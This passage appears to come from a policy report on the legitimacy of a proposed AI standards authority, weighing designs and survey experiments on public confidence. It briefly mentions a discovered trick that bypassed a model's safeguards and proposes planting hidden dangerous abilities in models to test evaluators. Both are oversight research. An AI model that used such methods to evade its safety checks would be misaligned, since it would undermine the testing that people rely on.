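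Outsiders would have to judge the authority by events more common than catastrophes. Incident reports are one source, especially those on near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in. But a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more honest reporting.

Testers can run more trials when they attack a model's safeguards. If they made 3,000 independent attempts of one kind and none succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate for that kind of attack below about 1 in 1,000. But a real attacker may try something the testers never thought of. Such tests also find real weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute discovered a trick that worked across the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

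Researchers could also test the authority's evaluators by training a hidden dangerous ability into some models and counting how often the evaluators missed it. The authority could publish predictions of each model's abilities and later compare them with what users discovered. A decision to delay a founder's model against that founder's wishes would also be informative, though it wouldn't prove that the threshold was in the right place.

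Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements are immature. Models quickly reach the top score on a benchmark, published results often omit uncertainty, and a developer may change a system after it has been certified. They propose certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, and describing early findings as provisional. This is sensible, but a certificate for good procedure is evidence of throughput legitimacy. Customers could easily take it to mean that the model is safe, much as employers took ACGIH's values for thresholds of harm.

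### Other ways to build it

The heads of all three companies had asked for some form of public authority, but the planned one is probably nobody's first choice. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's blueprint in June favoured a stronger government testing centre.

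Amodei's agency would fix the largest faults in the plan. It could bind Meta and foreign developers that sell in the United States, and elected politicians could set its purposes and change its rules. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that the president would control it. Since a Supreme Court decision in June, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and Trump had just declared that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This objection gained some support in November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff of the government's testing centre to report informally to one of its offices.

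Gadinis proposes that independent private experts write the standards and independent auditors check compliance, as in accounting. He recalls that the IASB's predecessor was a professional club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001, board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. He thinks AI companies already have most of the necessary processes. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. But the companies lack a common standard for auditors to check against.

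Under the December commitments, the companies will hire auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. In Gadinis's history, the accounting club reformed under pressure from a public regulator that could refuse its work. No agency now has that power over the AI companies. Accounting auditors also have an easier task, because they can compare a company's books with its bank statements. An AI auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests, but not that the threshold was strict enough.

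Nguyen and colleagues focus more on funding. They would separate three jobs that Hassabis gives to one body. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would evaluate the models. The companies would have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

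This is the most carefully designed of the proposals, and it would make it much harder for a company to buy a lenient threshold. It does not specify where the neutral funding would come from, and a foundation that owned shares in AI companies would hardly be neutral. It also treats the definition of "safe" as part of a specification. Neutral funding would protect the people who write that specification from the industry's influence, but they would still be choosing how much risk everyone else should bear. The seats that Nguyen and colleagues reserve for allied governments and public-interest groups would help only if they came with a vote on that choice.

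Austin argues that any system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable, and that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it. She quotes Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replies that nobody elected him to make that trade. Altman is right that any threshold short of a ban accepts some harm, as ICRP's dose limits do. But under the reported plan, people who would accept less harm than he does have no vote on the threshold and nowhere to appeal.

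## What survey experiments show about the three tests

Many people might not mind having no vote on the Standards Authority's thresholds if they trusted its experts or liked its results. Researchers can study this kind of perceived legitimacy by asking people.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different short descriptions of a body. One group might read that the body meets in public while another reads nothing about its meetings, and both groups rate it. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and anything else that affects their answers, so a difference in their average ratings probably comes from the description. An ordinary poll can't separate the effect of a body's openness from these other influences. People who trust the United Nations may also call it open, but perhaps only because they already trust it.

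### One sentence about the United Nations

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Most respondents read one favourable sentence about an international organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group only gave the rating. The survey had three rounds, one each on the UN's handling of military conflicts, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

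The table paraphrases the sentences from the round on conflicts and gives the average effect across all three rounds. Dellmuth and colleagues sort the sentences into procedure and performance, and the middle column matches them as closely as possible to the three tests.

| What respondents read | Nearest test | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | Output | 0.528 |
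| The UN responds on time | Throughput (efficacy) | 0.460 |
| The UN holds its meetings in public | Throughput (transparency) | 0.425 |
| UN interventions benefit everyone equally | Output | 0.383 |
| UN actions are effective | Output | 0.368 |
| All countries have an equal say | Input | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. They look small on an 11-point scale, but the largest was about the size of the existing gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues think repeated exposure in real life would have a bigger effect than one sentence. But most people never read about how the Security Council runs its meetings, and the effect of reading one sentence may wear off within days.

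The order of the rows deserves less weight, because the study compares each sentence only with the control group, not with the other sentences. The bottom row is also a poor test of input legitimacy. Its sentence is about whether governments have a say, not the people affected, and it is untrue of the Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. Respondents who knew about the vetoes may not have believed the sentence.

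The results varied a good deal between organisations. Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF. Only the ones about public meetings and democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on conflicts, and none raised confidence in its work on climate change. People may expect more of an organisation with more power, and the IMF has far-reaching authority while the UN's climate body has very little. That would fit Scharpf's view that the need for legitimacy grows with the stakes. But people also know less about the IMF, so a new fact may change their minds more easily. Three organisations are too few to separate these explanations.

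*Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) extends the analysis to the European Union, the African Union and two other regional organisations. Information about procedure and information about performance both still affected confidence, though more of the six qualities mattered for global organisations than for regional ones. If people respond to such information because they are unfamiliar with the organisations, early descriptions of a new AI standards body could shape opinion considerably, whether or not they were accurate.

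### Choosing a commission to build an underground line

In *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (2019), Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski varied several features of a public body at once, because people rarely learn one fact about such a body in isolation. They asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain to imagine a commission that would plan a new underground line. Each person saw three pairs of commissions and chose one from each pair. The commissions varied randomly in who sat on them, how much they published, how far they overran their budget, how they voted, and whether local authorities had to approve their decisions.

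Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, a 2018 summary of the research, report that the budget had the largest effect on which commission people chose. People were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10% than one that overspent by 20–30%. They also preferred directly elected members to independent experts or delegates from local government, and open documents to closed ones, but these features had smaller effects.

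That ranking depends partly on the options the researchers offered. Comparing overruns of 0–10% and 10–20% would probably have made the budget look less important, while including a commission that took bribes would have made process look more important. Cost is also only part of output, since a line can come in on budget and still leave the roads congested.

The respondents knew how each commission would perform, which people judging a body like the Standards Authority would not. A clean record after 50 model releases would be little evidence of whether a capability threshold was right. If people care most about results, they may judge an AI body by substitutes such as its founders' reputations or the number of companies that joined.

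Elected membership mattered somewhat more when the commission could carry out its decisions without local approval, but openness did not become more important. People seem to care more about who decides when nobody else can stop the decision. This suggests that a private body able to block a model's release would face harder questions about its board than one that only gave advice.

### When an AI system divides the budget

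In April 2019, researchers in Germany tested all three kinds of legitimacy with 572 members of a volunteer survey panel. Each participant read about 250 words on how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. In one version, EU politicians made the decision, as they do now. In another, an AI system made it alone, and in a third, it made proposals that politicians then passed.

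The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| A fair, satisfactory and appropriate process (throughput) | 0.35 lower | No reliable difference |
| Likelihood of reaching the budget's goals (output) | 0.22 lower | No reliable difference |
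| Approval of the decision (output) | 0.35 lower | No reliable difference |

People thought less of an identical budget when they believed an AI system had drawn it up, even though the text said the system used all available data to deliver the best results. The researchers had predicted that the system would score better than politicians on output. The result is consistent with a Gallup poll in which only 2% of American adults fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and another 29% trusted it somewhat.

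The sample was not representative, because nearly 60% of the participants had a university-level education. The throughput questions also measured general approval of the process more than any of Schmidt's five criteria. The experiment concerns an AI system that makes rules for people, so some of the hostility may not carry over to a standards body in which people make rules for AI.

The third version is closer to the cases in this report, since governments adopt ICRP's dose limits in much the same way. Letting politicians decide removed most of the objection to the AI system, but respondents still felt that citizens had too little part in the process. Even when politicians decided without the AI system, the average rating for participation was only 1.90 out of 5.

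### Does bad process hurt more than good process helps?

Schmidt claims that a bad process discredits good results, while a good process cannot make up for bad results. To test this, researchers would need to compare responses to a good process, a bad process and no information about the process. If average confidence in a body were 5.0 with no information, 5.4 with a good process and 4.2 with a bad one, the bad process would lower confidence by 0.8, twice the 0.4 by which the good process would raise it.

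Even that result would not be enough, because people tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, whatever the subject. The researchers would also have to show that the imbalance was greater for process than for results. They would then need to vary process and results together, to see whether a scandal hurts a successful body and whether fair procedure helps a failing one.

None of the three experiments does all this. Dellmuth and colleagues used only favourable sentences because unfavourable ones have stronger effects and would have made an effect too easy to find. Their study therefore covers only the benefit of good process, and they suggest that this benefit might disappear if people also learned that an organisation was ineffective.

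Strebel and colleagues compared an open commission with a closed one and included no neutral version, so they could not test whether secrecy reduces support more than openness increases it. They did vary both process and results. If secrecy spoiled good results, it should have reduced support more when spending was under control, but the effects of membership and openness largely did not depend on whether spending overran. This counts against a strong version of Schmidt's claim, although keeping documents private is a much milder fault than the nepotism that brought down the Santer Commission.

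The German experiment comes closest to showing that a process can discredit a result. But it changed who made the decision as well as how they made it, and it didn't test a process better than the present one.

This evidence leaves open whether bad process lowers confidence more than good process raises it. But Dellmuth and colleagues show that good process alone can raise confidence about as much as a claim of good results can.

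### Self-regulation as a way to head off the law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) examined a different kind of acceptance, people's willingness to let an industry regulate itself. They ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Respondents first said how much they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about companies' voluntary measures and answered again.

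The measures varied in strength and in whether half or all of the companies took part. A strong measure might require 70% recycled content in plastic containers, and a weak one 30%. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 4% when every company adopted a strong measure, and almost as far, to 16%, when every company adopted a weak one.

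The number of companies taking part affected support for a law more than how much recycled material each of them used. This is odd if people care mainly about plastic. If the companies are the same size and those outside the scheme use no recycled material, a scheme in which every company uses 30% gives an industry average of 30%, while one in which half of them use 70% gives an average of 35%. Yet the scheme that every company joined reduced support for a law more.

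A scheme that covers every company stops careful ones from losing business to careless ones, and its members can tighten it later. Wide participation matters even more for catastrophic AI risks, because a single developer outside the scheme could release the model that someone uses in an attack. But if every developer adopts the same loose threshold, any of them could release such a model.

The experiments were about the environment, so the figures may not apply to AI. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers expected because they were asked twice. Someone who stops demanding a law may have decided that the problem is smaller, without thinking that the companies have any right to make the rules. Still, activists and officials, who presumably knew more about the issues, reacted in the same direction as voters. If all the leading AI companies joined a weak standards body,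 that might reduce the pressure for a law more than if a few of them adopted a strict standard.

### What Americans say about AI rule-makers

Several recent polls asked about AI directly, though polls can't isolate causes as experiments do. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published the day before Hassabis proposed his standards body, reports a survey of 1,690 American adults. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to disclose their safety-test results. 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. While 43% thought that regulations drafted by industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

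This distrust is compatible with the findings of Malhotra and colleagues. People may dislike industry-drafted rules in general and still be reassured when they hear that every company has agreed to a specific one.

Other polls also found strong support for safety rules. Austin cites one in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". She also cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. More people favoured the pause than the regulation, even though a pause would probably require federal regulation, so the answers seem to depend a good deal on wording.

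People tend to say yes when asked only whether they support safety. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll that instead made voters choose between policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. Because the institute favours stricter rules, its descriptions of the alternatives deserve scrutiny.

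*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025. Eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI, but respondents agreed little on who should regulate it.

Support for "independent" standards or review does not resolve that disagreement, because "independent" can mean different things. A body that AI companies jointly fund might be independent of the company whose model is being tested but not of the industry as a whole. A federal agency might be independent of the industry but not of the White House. These polls also covered only Americans, although a model released in the United States could help someone start an epidemic anywhere.

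### Acceptance and the right to make rules

People can accept a rule-maker that does not deserve their acceptance, often because they lack the facts. Many countries relied for years on ACGIH's chemical limits, although the studies ACGIH cited contradicted many of them. A survey of factory workers in the 1970s might well have found high confidence in the limits, but that confidence would not have made the air safer. People can also make the opposite mistake, as the German participants did when they rated a budget lower because of who had drawn it up.

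Public opinion still matters to normative legitimacy, particularly on the input test. If people consistently want elected representatives to approve a powerful body's decisions, that is a reason to give those representatives a say. This preference can count even if the people who hold it don't understand radiation or virology, but a belief that a particular threshold is safe needs evidence.

An average can also hide the views of the people most at risk. A national survey would include few nuclear workers, so it could show broad approval for a dose limit that most of them thought too high. Even an accurate measure of opinion doesn't settle whether a majority is entitled to impose a risk on a minority.

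It is also uncertain whether favourable answers lead to compliance that requires sacrifice, which Scharpf expected from legitimacy. None of the four experiments tests this, because respondents give up nothing by saying they have confidence in the IMF or by choosing one imaginary commission over another. Dellmuth and colleagues point to comparisons in which survey experiments matched real outcomes well. These support the method in general, but they can't show that a company would delay a profitable model because it respected the body that asked it to.

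Only a handful of developers would have to comply with a capability threshold, and firms may judge rule-makers differently from the public. In an experiment with 121 managers of firms in Ho Chi Minh City, those prompted to think about worker safety preferred changes to a regulation suggested by other firms over changes suggested by chemical safety experts. They did so even without knowing where the suggestions came from, so the firms' proposals may have suited them better. Learning that other firms had taken part improved the managers' view of the government's authority to regulate, but not of the regulation itself. The sample was small, and the regulator was a state. If AI developers react similarly, giving them a larger part in writing a threshold could make them more cooperative but the public more suspicious.
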